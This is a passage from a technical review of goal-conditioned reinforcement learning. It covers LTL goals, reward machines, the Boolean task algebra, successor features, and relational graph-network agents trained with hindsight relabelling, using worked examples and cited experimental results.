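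If $p$ is one in a hundred million, an agent that practises for a million steps has only about a 1% chance of seeing either button do anything. If it sees nothing, it has to guess. More practice would help in this environment, but for any fixed amount of practice, $p$ can be so small that the agent will probably still have to guess.

Discounted reward avoids the problem because distant successes count for very little. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$, pressing the right button has a value of about 0.0000001, so an agent that guesses wrong loses almost nothing. LTL, however, gives a success a billion steps away the same weight as one on the next step.

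Neither version of the coffee task is learnable in the theorem's sense, even the one that ends with delivery. An agent that has not delivered the coffee after a thousand steps might still do so later. Jackermeier and colleagues call the version that ends with delivery "finite-horizon" because an agent can complete it in finite time, but Yang and colleagues use the term more strictly, for goals whose success or failure is decided by a fixed deadline. Requiring delivery within 100 steps would make the coffee task learnable in their sense.

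Other ways to avoid the theorem are to assume something about the environment, accept a guarantee that may be vacuous, or change what the formula means. Discounting is one such change, and it can alter which policy is best. Suppose a safe route to deliver the coffee takes 20 steps, while a shortcut takes 10 steps with a 20% chance of breaking an ornament. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the safe route is worth $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14, and the shortcut $0.8 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.31. The discounted agent therefore takes the shortcut, whereas an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula takes the safe route.

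Shao develops a learning method, proves that it is optimal for LTL goals, and criticises earlier methods with such proofs because users can't tell how to set their parameters. This proof is compatible with the theorem, which rules out a bound on the practice needed in an unknown environment. The high success rates of StructLTL and GenZ-LTL are also compatible with the theorem, because it concerns the worst possible environment, and a robot that moves between coloured zones rarely has to wait millions of steps to find out what an action does.

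### Who supplies the words

The main limitation of all these experiments is that people chose the facts that goals can refer to, such as those about coffee, offices and ornaments, and wrote the labelling function that detects them. Jackermeier and colleagues list their reliance on a correct labelling function as a limitation that earlier methods share. StructLTL also has to be given the possible combinations of facts in advance.

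In the zone environments, the sensors make the agent's task even easier. The lidar detects each colour separately, so the robot doesn't have to work out from an image where the green zones are. These experiments provide convincing evidence for two of the four features that Davidson and Gureckis want from a goal, temporal extension and compositionality, but they mostly assume a third, grounding. Some of León and colleagues' agents had a harder task because they received images, but a supplied event detector still signalled when they had reached the sword.

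We can also conclude less about the agent from its success, because hand-written programs, not the network, handle most of the goal's structure over time. In StructLTL, the automaton records that the agent has the coffee, a search program lists the possible plans, and a circuit-design algorithm writes the subgoals. The network's achievement is still substantial, since it learns how to move, what combinations such as "crate and vase" require, and which plans are likely to work.

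A fixed vocabulary also limits the goals. An agent trained with "coffee", "office" and "ornament" can attempt any goal that combines those three facts, but not "bring tea". A person would only need to be told what tea is. Jackermeier and colleagues mention work from 2026 on facts with adjustable parameters, which would loosen this restriction.

Researchers have also tried to infer the reward machine from experience. It is easier to infer than the labels because the rewards contain clues to its structure. Suppose an agent visits the office on one run and earns nothing, then on another run visits the coffee and then the office and earns 1. A machine with a single working state can't account for both results, so there must be at least one more state, and further runs narrow down what that state records. Zhe Xu and colleagues inferred the machine and the policy together in 2020, and in 2023 Toro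 Icarte and colleagues studied how to learn machines when the agent can observe only part of its surroundings. Both methods still need someone to provide the labels.

Learning the labels is harder, and work on it is more recent. Jackermeier and colleagues cite two attempts. Andrew Li and colleagues (2025) ground the terms of a formal language using limited data, and Roko Parac and colleagues (2026) turn a task description in ordinary language into a reward machine that works from images. Large pretrained models could serve as event detectors in such systems, since they already connect many words to images.

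Learned detectors make mistakes, and an automaton's state can carry those mistakes forward. Suppose a detector wrongly reports coffee at 1% of steps. After 50 steps without coffee, there is a 39% chance that the automaton has already moved to "carrying coffee", and it has no transition back. The agent can then collect its reward by walking to the office without coffee. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses how to infer an automaton from labels that contain such errors.

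## Combining learned goals with and, or and not

An agent can also take on a new goal by combining what it has learned about old ones. Averaging its behaviour for the old goals won't work, as Abel and Ho's example of the rat and the cheeses shows.

Averaging the rewards can fail too. Imagine a robot at a crossing of four corridors, which lead to a blue plate (2 steps away), a white mug (3 steps), a white plate (4 steps) and a blue mug (8 steps). Each step subtracts 0.1 from the robot's total reward, and picking up an item that fits the goal adds 1. The run ends when the robot picks something up. The robot has learned to fetch a mug and, separately, to fetch something blue, and now its owner wants a blue mug. If the new reward is the average of the two old ones, the blue mug earns 1, but the white mug and the blue plate each earn 0.5. After subtracting the steps, the total is 0.3 for the blue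 plate and 0.2 for the blue mug, so the robot brings the plate.

Another idea is to score each step by the lower of its values for the two tasks. A step towards the white mug has a value of 0.7 for the mug task and 0.6 for the blue task, since the robot could still turn back for the blue plate. The step therefore scores 0.6, while a step in any other direction scores 0.5, so the robot sets off towards the white mug. One step later, turning back scores 0.6 and going on scores 0.5, so the robot walks back and forth forever. This happens because an ordinary value reflects only the best item for each task, which here is the nearest one, and the blue mug is not the nearest for either task.

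### A value for every end state

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem for tasks in which the agent has to finish in one of several end states. Their agent learns an *extended value function* $\bar Q(s,g,a)$, which gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then heading for the end state $g$. During training, finishing anywhere other than $g$ carries a penalty so large that no saving in steps could justify it. The agent thus learns how to reach every end state, including those the current task doesn't reward. The ordinary value is the highest of the extended values:

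$$Q(s,a) = \max_{g} \bar Q(s,g,a)$$

The rules for combining two tasks A and B are:

$$\bar Q_{A \vee B} = \max\{\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B\}, \qquad \bar Q_{A \wedge B} = \min\{\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B\}, \qquad \bar Q_{\neg A} = (\bar Q_{U} + \bar Q_{\varnothing}) - \bar Q_A$$

Here $\vee$ means "or", $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The function $\bar Q_U$ belongs to the *universal task*, in which every end state earns the higher reward, and $\bar Q_\varnothing$ belongs to the *empty task*, in which no end state does.

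The robot pursues $\{g_2, g_3\}$ in the mug task and $\{g_1, g_2\}$ in the blue task. The table gives the value of heading straight from the crossing to each end state.

| End state | Mug | Blue | Mug and blue | Mug or blue | Not mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$: blue plate | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $g_2$: blue mug | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| $g_3$: white mug | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
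| $g_4$: white plate | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The robot goes to the end state with the highest number in the relevant column. For "mug and blue" it goes to the blue mug, and for "mug or blue" it goes to the blue plate, the nearest item that qualifies. The rules also apply to longer expressions, so for "mug and not blue" the robot goes to the white mug.

The method works because each value is the penalty for the walk plus the reward at the end. The penalty for walking to a given item is the same in every task, so taking the lower of two values amounts to taking the lower of two final rewards. This requires all the tasks to share one environment, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result, and to differ only in the rewards for their end states. The rules of Boolean logic also require only two possible final rewards, one for wanted end states and one for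 unwanted.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algebra in a grid of four rooms. Their agent trained on two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms, and could then do all 16 tasks that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not". With 40 end states, the agent needed 7 training tasks, compared with 40 for an earlier method that could combine tasks only with "or". The algebra also worked when a neural network learned from images. An agent trained to collect blue objects and to collect squares could then collect a blue square, or an object that was blue or square but not both.

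Counting tasks overstates how far the agent generalises. Forty end states have about a trillion subsets, and each subset is a task, but the agent has practised reaching all 40 states. Even when a combined task is new, the agent finishes in a state it has practised reaching.

### What "and" and "not" mean here

In the algebra, "and" can only mean reaching one end state that satisfies both tasks, not achieving two things in turn. A white mug and a blue plate therefore wouldn't satisfy a request for a mug and something blue, though they might in ordinary English.

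The rat's goal is of the other kind, because it has to collect two small cheeses on the way to the big one. The algebra can handle this only if the state records what the rat has eaten. The rat can then finish at the big cheese in four end states: having eaten only the blue cheese, only the pink cheese, both or neither. The blue-cheese goal is met by "blue only" and "both", and the pink-cheese goal by "pink only" and "both", so combining the goals with "and" correctly leaves only "both". But the rat must already have learned a route that collects both cheeses, and each extra small cheese doubles the number of end states, so ten would make 1,024.

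"Not" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. A person told not to fetch a mug can stay where they are, but the robot's best option under "not mug" is to fetch a plate, because the rule turns every unwanted end state into a wanted one. The rule also doesn't forbid anything the robot does on the way to an end state.

### Adding order and prohibitions

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) extended the algebra to goals written in temporal logic. In one example, a simulated robot has to go to a button and then to a cylinder without entering a blue region. Skills for reaching the button and the cylinder are not enough, because the shortest route to either may cross a blue region.

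They solve this by recording, during each stage, whether a fact that should stay fixed has changed. Being at the button after staying out of the blue region and being there after entering it then count as different end states, so the algebra can be used to select the right one. Software converts the formula into a reward machine, plans over it to find which transition to aim for at each stage and which to avoid, and combines the learned values accordingly. In the example, this produces a skill for "button and not blue", followed by one for "cylinder and not blue".

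Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that the resulting policy completes any achievable task, provided that actions have no random effects and the agent can satisfy every condition in the machine from any state. The kitchen door that locks behind the agent violates the second requirement. Even where the guarantee holds, the policy may take a longer route than necessary, because it finds the best way to finish each stage without considering the next.

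In a grid-world office, the agent practised 11 basic skills for 100,000 steps and then carried out four tasks without further training. The longest was to deliver mail until none remained, deliver coffee while people were in the office, and then patrol the rooms, all without breaking a decoration. The agent performed almost as well as possible, while ordinary Q-learning failed completely on the longest task with 400,000 steps of practice. With images as input, the results were near-optimal on average, but small errors in the skills sometimes added up to failure on the harder tasks, such as repeatedly collecting objects that were blue or square but never both.

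Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that the method also needs a manageable list of end states. Their agent avoids the list by taking the highest or lowest of ordinary values, the same shortcut that sent the robot back and forth. This is safe because the agent uses the result only as a potential-based bonus during further training, which leaves the best policy unchanged. In a simulation with drawers and boxes, the agent learned to pick up three boxes in turn, although none of the recordings it had learned from involved more than one box. Agents without this bonus learned nothing. However, the agent must be trained for each new task.

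### Two value functions are enough

Every number in the last three columns of the table comes from either the universal task or the empty task. For the four end states, the universal values are 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, and the empty values are −0.2, −0.8, −0.3 and −0.4. Each combined task uses the universal values for its desired end states and the empty values for the rest.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) proved in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that this always holds when actions are deterministic. An agent therefore has to learn only two value functions, however many end states there are. Tasks can then be combined by taking the intersection of their sets of end states for "and", the union for "or" and the complement for "not". For the robot, $\{g_2,g_3\} \cap \{g_1,g_2\} = \{g_2\}$, the blue mug. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had noticed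 the pattern in 2022 but had not worked out how far it simplifies the method.

For any end state the robot can reach, the universal and empty values differ by the same amount, 1 in the example, so a single value function and that constant would be enough. The agent has learned a goal-conditioned policy and an estimate of the penalty for each journey. A short conventional program does the logic by crossing items off a list.

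The experiments agree with the proof. In a grid of 16 rooms, the original method learned six value functions and the new one learned two. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found that both methods reached the same returns after enough training, but the new one reached them sooner and combined tasks faster. When the agent learned from images, the original method needed fewer training steps per value function but more in total. In the office, where Skill Machines already used two value functions, learning 13 of them did not improve performance.

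### When actions have uncertain results

The proof fails if actions have more than one possible result. For example, a drinks machine charges 0.5 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0.125 for a "surprise" button that dispenses one or the other at random, and a drink the customer wants is worth 1. Someone who wants tea should press the tea button, which is worth 0.5, since the surprise button is worth only 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. Someone happy with either drink should press the surprise button, which is worth 0.875.

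An agent that has learned to get tea and to get coffee as separate goals will miss this. Under each goal, the other drink counts as a failure, so the surprise button looks bad. If the agent takes the maximum of the two goals' values, it chooses a specific drink, worth 0.5.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's counterexample is a larger version of this machine. It has $n$ end states and one action for every non-empty set of them. The action for a set of size $k$ carries a penalty of $0.5/k^2$ and leads to a random member of the set. A larger set has a smaller penalty but risks an unwanted result, and the penalties are balanced so that each set of wanted end states has its own best action. With 10 end states there are 1,023 non-empty sets, and each additional end state roughly doubles the number. Therefore, no method that chooses among the values of a small collection of policies can be optimal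 in every environment of this kind.

This worst case is unusual because the agent also needs exponentially many actions. Ordinary slips do less damage. The two researchers made the agent slip in a random direction with a probability of up to 0.5. At low slip probabilities, both methods stayed close to the best possible return. At a probability of 0.5, both fell short, and the original method did worse than the new one, especially when the task contained many negations. In the 16-room grid, where a wanted room earns 2, the original method's average return was 0.2 lower than the new method's when less than a fifth of the terms were negated, and 2.34 lower when more than four fifths were. The 2.34 figure comes from only seven observations, but the gap also grew steadily across the groups in between.

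Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that errors build up because the "not" rule combines three estimated values, while the new method does its logic on exact sets. The difference disappeared in the image-based environment, where only one of the five tasks contained a negation.

### Combining goals by weighted sums

*Successor features* let an agent combine goals by degree instead of by logic. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features $\phi$ of each step, such as food found and water found. The successor features $\psi^\pi$ of a policy are the discounted totals of those features that the agent can expect if it follows the policy:

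$$r = \phi \cdot w, \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The weights $w$ represent what the agent currently wants, while $\psi^\pi$ depends only on how it behaves and how the environment responds. For example, an animal might have two habitual routes, one yielding 4 units of food and 1 of water, and the other 1 of food and 3 of water. When it is hungry, with weights of 2 for food and 1 for water, the routes are worth 9 and 5. When it is thirsty, with weights of 1 and 3, they are worth 7 and 10, so it can switch routes at once without relearning anything.

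The animal can also do better than choose a whole route. At each step it can take the action with the highest value under any of the policies it knows:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the values are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy the agent started with. The resulting policy need not be optimal. A third route might yield 3 units of each, which is best when food and water matter equally, but the animal may never find it by comparing the two routes it knows.

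Weighted sums can't replace the logical rules. Suppose the robot has one feature for picking up a mug and another for picking up something blue. For "mug or blue", the white mug and the blue plate must each be worth 1, so both weights are 1 and the blue mug is worth 2 instead of 1. For "mug and blue", the white mug and the blue plate must each be worth 0, so both weights are 0 and the blue mug is worth 0 instead of 1. A separate feature for each of the four items would solve the problem, but that would mean listing the end states again.

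The theorem about combining several objectives in a single reward also limits them to weighted sums. When a reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, the usual approach is to use the closest one that is, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. How well that works depends on the features. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the best features for three broad families of tasks, including reaching a random state, and finds that they are the same for all three. The result assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy.

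Weighted sums are more useful when the weights can change from state to state. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) train a controller that sets the weights at every step and present a method for selecting which basic policies to learn. Selecting policies matters because the number needed to cover all fixed weighted sums often grows exponentially with the number of features. In a simulated mining task with three features, two or three basic policies were enough for near-optimal results.

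Changing weights can also make an agent do things in a particular order. In a 10-by-10 grid, Alegre and colleagues' agent learned to collect every item of one type before touching the other, while an agent trained from scratch failed. Their controller had to practise the task first, so this was faster learning rather than zero-shot performance.

### How close this comes to the way people combine goals

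Abel and Ho describe the assumptions behind the Boolean Task Algebra as minor, which is true for a robot that fetches one object at a time, but the assumptions exclude many of the ways people combine goals. The dodgeball game from the simulated bedroom awards a point for each hit and deducts a fraction of a point for each throw. The algebra cannot represent this score because it treats each end state as either wanted or not. Successor features could weigh hits against throws, but they have no general way to express "a ball or a block, but not both". People combine weighted scores and logical conditions in one game without apparent effort.

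Skill Machines come closest, since they cover "and", "or", "not", order and prohibitions. They could probably express the game of throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything, if someone supplied detectors for those conditions. Of the methods here that work without further training, they offer the best evidence that an agent can combine what it has learned in ways it never practised.

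All of these methods are much weaker at combining goals with new knowledge. The runner who discovers that stretching prevents injuries can start stretching the same day. The robot's values have the layout of the corridors built into them, so if someone blocks the corridor to the blue mug and opens a longer route, the robot will still head for the blocked corridor. No combination of its old values will lead it along the detour. Successor features separate what the agent wants from how the world works, so the agent needs only new weights for a new desire, but it must still relearn the features' expected totals to take account of a new fact about the world.

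## Training experiments with goals about objects and relations

An agent that stores a separate entry for every mug and plate has to learn something new whenever its owner buys another plate. Planning researchers have long avoided this problem by describing the world as objects and the relations between them. Recent training experiments describe both the state and the goal to neural networks in the same way.

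### A tower of blocks in logical notation

Suppose a table holds three blocks, with c on top of a, and b standing by itself. A *first-order* description consists of objects, here the blocks, and *predicates*, which are properties or relations that objects can have. The predicate on(x, y) means that x sits directly on y, and clear(x) means that nothing sits on x. Filling in particular objects turns a predicate into an *atom*, such as on(c, a), which is either true or false. A state is the set of all the true atoms:

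$$s = \{\text{on}(c,a),\ \text{ontable}(a),\ \text{ontable}(b),\ \text{clear}(b),\ \text{clear}(c)\}$$

A goal is a set of atoms too. The goal {on(a, b), on(b, c)} describes a tower with a at the top and c at the bottom, and any state that contains both atoms satisfies it. The agent can build the tower in three moves, by putting c on the table, b on c, and then a on b. The goal doesn't specify this order, but an agent that starts by putting a on b will have to take it off again before it can move b.

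This goal names particular blocks, whereas a *lifted* goal uses variables, as in on(X, Y) and on(Y, Z), where X, Y and Z must be different blocks. Any tower of three blocks satisfies this lifted goal, so with ten blocks there are 720 ways to achieve it. The bedroom games also used variables, as in "some dodgeball".

### Why a fixed list of inputs fails

The simplest way to give a network this information is to number all the possible atoms and enter a 1 for each true one. With $n$ blocks and the three predicates above, the list has $n^2 + n$ entries, which is 12 for three blocks and 2,550 for fifty. A network built for 12 inputs can't represent a fourth block. Reserving spare entries doesn't help much, because they are always 0 during training, so the network never learns to use them. The network also has to learn about on(a, b) and on(b, c) separately, although they use the same relation.

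Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, compared fixed-slot and relational encodings of the input. Their models learned from example plans, not from reward, and predicted the next state of a plan. After training on problems with about four to seven blocks, the fixed-slot models solved none of the larger problems, while the best relational model solved half. This gap slightly exaggerates the advantage of the relational encoding, because one fixed-slot model also failed on problems of the size it had trained on.

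Reinforcement learning researchers tried relational descriptions early. In 2001 Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens combined Q-learning with decision trees that test logical conditions, such as whether any block sits on the one that has to move. The conditions contain variables, so a tree learned with a few blocks could also work with more. Trees that predicted which actions were good carried over better to larger problems than trees that predicted values, because values depend on how many steps remain, and larger problems take more steps.

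In 2018 Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents without hand-written predicates. Their network divided an image into cells and used attention to compare every cell with every other. In a game of coloured keys and locked boxes, the agents solved longer chains of boxes and used different combinations of key and lock than they had seen in training. This showed that a network can learn to use relations from pixels. But those relations exist only in the network's weights, so nobody can use them to state a new goal.

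### Passing messages along relations

A *graph neural network* can read a set of atoms of any size, and *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) describes it as a standard choice for this kind of problem. The version in most of the experiments below keeps a list of numbers for each object, all zero at the start. In every round, each true atom sends a message to each object it mentions, and each object updates its numbers:

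$$f_{i+1}(o) = f_i(o) + U\big(f_i(o),\ \text{agg}\{m_{q,o}\}\big)$$

Here $f_i(o)$ is the list for object $o$ after $i$ rounds, and $m_{q,o}$ is the message from atom $q$. The function agg combines the messages, for example by taking the largest value in each position, and $U$ is a learned function. Each predicate has its own learned function for computing messages. Extra atoms with their own predicates, such as goal-on(a, b), represent the goal. Adding a block adds atoms but no new functions, so the same network runs on three blocks or fifty.

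This design can't distinguish every pair of states. Suppose the goal is a on b and c on d. In one state the blocks are already like that, and in another a is on d and c is on b. In both states, each upper block sits on one block and should sit on one block. The network starts with identical numbers for all four blocks, so b and d receive identical messages in every round and their numbers stay identical. It therefore gives both states the same value, although one satisfies the goal and the other is three moves away from it.

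Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, searched for such pairs in small problems from 18 standard planning domains, or versions of them, and found none in 11. As a simple remedy, a program can mark each goal atom as already true or not yet true. With these marks, a network could in principle represent the exact distance to the goal in 14 of the 18. The confusing pairs are also rare in some domains, such as the blocks problems, which had a few dozen among more than 100,000 distinct states.

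The exact limit is that these networks can only express properties that a logical formula with two variables and counting can express. "Key k opens lock l" needs a third variable if the atoms give only the shapes of keys and locks, because the formula has to mention the key, the lock and the shape they share. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reported that, as the theory predicts, networks learned optimal policies where two variables were enough and failed to where three were necessary.

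Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, loosened the limit by keeping numbers for every pair of objects and adding atoms that link the pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z). They trained the networks on the true distances to the goal, so their results concern what the architecture can represent, not reinforcement learning. In a delivery domain with trucks and an airplane, success rose from 10 of 20 test problems to all 20. In one with keys and locks, it rose from 9 to 15. But in a simple domain where a robot carries balls between rooms, success fell from 18 of 18 to 11, probably because training with the extra messages was slower and hadn't finished.

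### Learning from the wrong tower

Even if a network can represent a good policy, training still has to find it. A tower of 14 named blocks has one correct order out of about 87 billion, so an agent that starts with random moves will practically never build it. If the reward is −1 for every step until the tower is complete, it doesn't distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones.

*Hindsight relabelling*, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 as Hindsight Experience Replay, lets an agent learn from failed attempts. The algorithm replaces the original goal with something the agent did achieve and stores the attempt as a success for that new goal. This is valid because the blocks behave the same way whatever the agent is trying to build. A goal-conditioned policy can learn from the relabelled attempt how to reach the new goal, and may apply some of what it learns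 to other goals.

*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) compared three forms the new goal can take. Suppose the original goal is a tower with block 1 on 2, 2 on 3, and 3 on 4, but the attempt ends with 3 on 4 and, elsewhere on the table, 7 on 5 and 5 on 6.

- *Full state*: the new goal is every atom in the final state, including the position of every block that has nothing to do with the tower.
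- *Subset of the goal*: the new goal is on(3, 4), the only part of the original goal that the agent achieved.
- *Lifted subset*: the algorithm replaces the blocks in the original goal with variables and looks for the largest part of the pattern that appears anywhere. It finds a tower of three, so the new goal is on(7, 5) and on(5, 6).

In the lifted version, the algorithm keeps only patterns whose atoms are connected through shared objects wherever the original goal's atoms were. Without this rule, two separate pairs of stacked blocks could count as part of a tower, because they contain two "on" atoms, as a tower of three does.

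The last two forms create a curriculum automatically. At first, the agent's attempts achieve at most one atom of the goal, so the relabelled goals contain one atom and the agent learns to put one block on another. Once it can do that, its attempts more often achieve two atoms, and the relabelled goals grow. In the blocks domain, the average size of the relabelled goals and the length of the successful attempts increased during training. With lifted goals, the average goal size first fell while the agent was learning to take towers apart. Goals relabelled with the full state don't grow in this way, because the description of a whole table is long from the first attempt.

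### Results on larger problems

Ståhlberg and Geffner trained their networks on small problems and tested them on 100 larger ones from each domain. The network receives the applicable actions as additional objects and estimates a value for each action. At test time, a program excludes any action that leads back to a state the agent has already visited, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest value. The table gives the number of test problems solved. LAMA is a well-known planning program that searches for a solution and can backtrack.

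| Domain | Training size | Test size | Full state | Subset | Lifted | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 2–14 blocks | 20–50 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Carrying balls between rooms | 1–19 balls | 30–129 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Running an elevator | 1–19 people | 30–80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tightening nuts | 1–14 nuts | 25–50 | 74 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Visiting every cell | grid size 2–12 | 16–30 | 49 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
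| Collecting rewards on a grid | grid size 2–12 | 16–29 | 0 | 72 | 58 | 99 |
| Making snacks, some gluten-free | 1–6 children | 13–50 | 59 | 100 | 56 | 24 |
| Making snacks, no allergies | 1–10 children | 20–119 | 53 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Delivering packages to one place | 1–5 packages | 6–10 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 99 |
| Planning hikes | 1–6 couples | 10–26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

The researchers' overall success rates are 51.0% for full states, 82.4% for subsets, 78.6% for lifted subsets and 80.8% for LAMA. These rates count five domains twice because the researchers also trained networks there on a more limited set of small problems. Counting each row of the table once gives 53%, 77%, 73% and 71%. Either way, a network that never backtracks roughly matched LAMA, a strong search program. The network's solutions were often shorter, averaging 97 steps on the blocks problems with lifted relabelling, compared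 with 233 for the first solution LAMA found.

For each figure, the researchers did ten training runs and chose the best one using a separate set of problems. The figures therefore do not show how well a typical run performs. Ståhlberg and Geffner say that the high score for gluten-free snacks is due in large part to this selection.

Their explanation for that domain points to a weakness in hindsight relabelling itself, which teaches an agent much less about what to avoid than about how to reach goals. An agent that gives the gluten-free bread to children who could eat anything can no longer feed the children who need it. But some children have eaten, which is part of the goal, so the algorithm stores the attempt as a success. The agent gets no training data showing that the original goal had become impossible.

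The delivery agents failed for a different reason. The truck holds one package, and random driving almost never brings two packages to the same address, so the relabelled goals rarely included more than one package. On the large grids, the researchers suspect that even 100 rounds of messages may not have connected distant cells.

Subsets did slightly better than lifted subsets overall, but plain subsets are useless when the goal has only one atom. In a maze where the agent had to reach one particular cell, ten runs totalling 120 hours produced no successful attempt to learn from. With lifted relabelling, which replaced the target with whatever cell the agent had reached, the agent learned to solve every test maze.

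A follow-up paper, *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem of long sequences by giving the agent bigger steps. Before every decision, a short search keeps only states in which some atom becomes true for the first time in that search, and the network then chooses among these states. Picking up and delivering a package takes two of these steps, however large the map is. The resulting policies outperformed LAMA on a competition benchmark with problems of up to 488 blocks. The search needs an exact model of what every action does, so part of this success is due to conventional planning.

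### Facts with parameters, and facts learned from images

The block-stacking agents receive a perfect list of true atoms, and their goals describe a final state. Temporal logic adds order and prohibitions, but the agents trained on it so far had a short list of fixed facts. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by allowing predicates with parameters inside LTL formulas. For example, a goal can require a simulated robot arm to hold a certain cube with its gripper at position (x, y, z), where the coordinates can be any numbers in a range.

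Each predicate has its own small network, which turns the parameters into the code that the policy takes as input. Nearby positions can therefore have similar codes. An alternative is to divide the space into bins and learn a code for each, which requires hundreds or thousands of codes. On formulas for a four-legged robot moving between coloured zones, the new method succeeded 95% to nearly 100% of the time, and the alternatives generally did much worse.

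This wasn't enough for the arm. Success stayed near zero because an untrained arm will practically never grasp the right cube and carry it to the right place at the right angle. Cloete and colleagues therefore added a potential-based bonus for getting closer to making each fact true. Scoring "holding the cube and at the target" by whichever fact is further from true draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. So they marked "holding" as a fact that stays true while the arm does other things, and the bonus rewards achieving such facts first. Success rose to between 76% and 97%, depending on the formula. People supplied the marks, the rough distance measures, and the tests for whether each fact is true.

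*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for those tests in a simpler setting. The agent sees an image of a grid containing an egg, a pickaxe, a door and lava. While it learns to act, it also has to learn which facts are true in each image, with only the formulas and the rewards as clues. If the goal forbids lava and the agent receives −1 when it steps onto a square, the image at that moment probably shows the agent on lava.

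To use such clues, the method runs a network's guesses about each image through the automaton for the formula to predict the reward, then adjusts the guesses to bring the prediction closer to the actual reward. Several interpretations might fit one formula, but far fewer fit all 10,000 formulas used in training. On tasks with a prohibition, where success scores 1 and a violation scores −1, the agent averaged 0.990, compared with 0.992 for an agent given perfect labels. On sequences longer than those used in training, both scored about 0.75. In a second environment with continuous movement, neither agent learned the tasks with prohibitions, although the network still identified the facts more than 95% of the time.

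These facts all describe the agent's location, and exactly one is true at a time. Recognising on(a, b) in a picture is harder, because the network has to pick out two objects and determine whether a is on b. Pannacci and colleagues leave facts that go beyond the agent's location to later work.

### New objects, new arrangements and new relations

Generalising to more objects is the best established of these three abilities. Agents that practised with at most 14 blocks built towers with 50, and agents in several other domains also handled more objects than they had practised with. These results are empirical and don't guarantee success with any number of objects, but such guarantees are possible for symbolic rules. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) replaces the objects in demonstrations with variables and proves conditions under which the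 resulting rules work for any number of objects.

The new blocks are all interchangeable, though, so an extra block adds more atoms of a familiar kind but no unfamiliar shape to grasp. In *Graph-Structured Policy Learning for Multi-Goal Manipulation Tasks*, Klee, Biza and Platt (2022) trained a simulated robot on depth images to build 124 block structures with a single network. When they introduced a cylinder and a smaller roof piece, the robot needed up to 50,000 more steps of practice to build the new structures 90% of the time. Earlier training sped up this learning, but the robot couldn't build the new structures zero-shot. Its goal input was also a position in a list of structures, so each new structure required a new entry.

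There is good but narrow evidence that agents can handle new arrangements of known relations. The blocks agents built towers in orders they had never seen, but the test goals were larger versions of the training goals, and each was a list of atoms to make true together. The agents also never received a lifted goal, which has variables in place of named blocks. Ståhlberg and Geffner's algorithm uses variables to choose a relabelled goal, but it fills in named blocks before passing the goal to the network. For a goal like "build any tower of three", a program could pick three blocks and give the agent their names, but picking well is part of the task because some towers take fewer moves than others. PlatoLTL tests a wider range of arrangements, including sequences and prohibitions, though its predicates describe the robot's own position and grip more than how objects relate to one another.

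None of these agents could accept a goal with a new relation. Ståhlberg and Geffner's network must have a message function for every predicate before training starts, and PlatoLTL also fixes its predicates in advance. The agent that learned from images learned what its facts looked like, but the researchers had given it the list of facts. A network that represents pairs of objects can learn to compute a new relation from two old ones, such as whether a key fits a lock from the shape of each, but goals still can't include that relation.

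A designer can define such relations by hand. For example, "x is somewhere above y" means that a chain of "on" relations connects x to y. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) found in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* that adding derived atoms of this kind let networks solve domains that had been beyond the two-variable limit. But the network still has to train with the new atoms, because it starts without a message function for "above".

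## Training experiments with subgoals and layered control

An agent can use a short search to plan in bigger steps, such as picking up a package, but only if someone supplies an exact model of every action. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is meant to let agents learn the bigger steps from experience. One policy selects the next broad step, and another selects the movements to carry it out.

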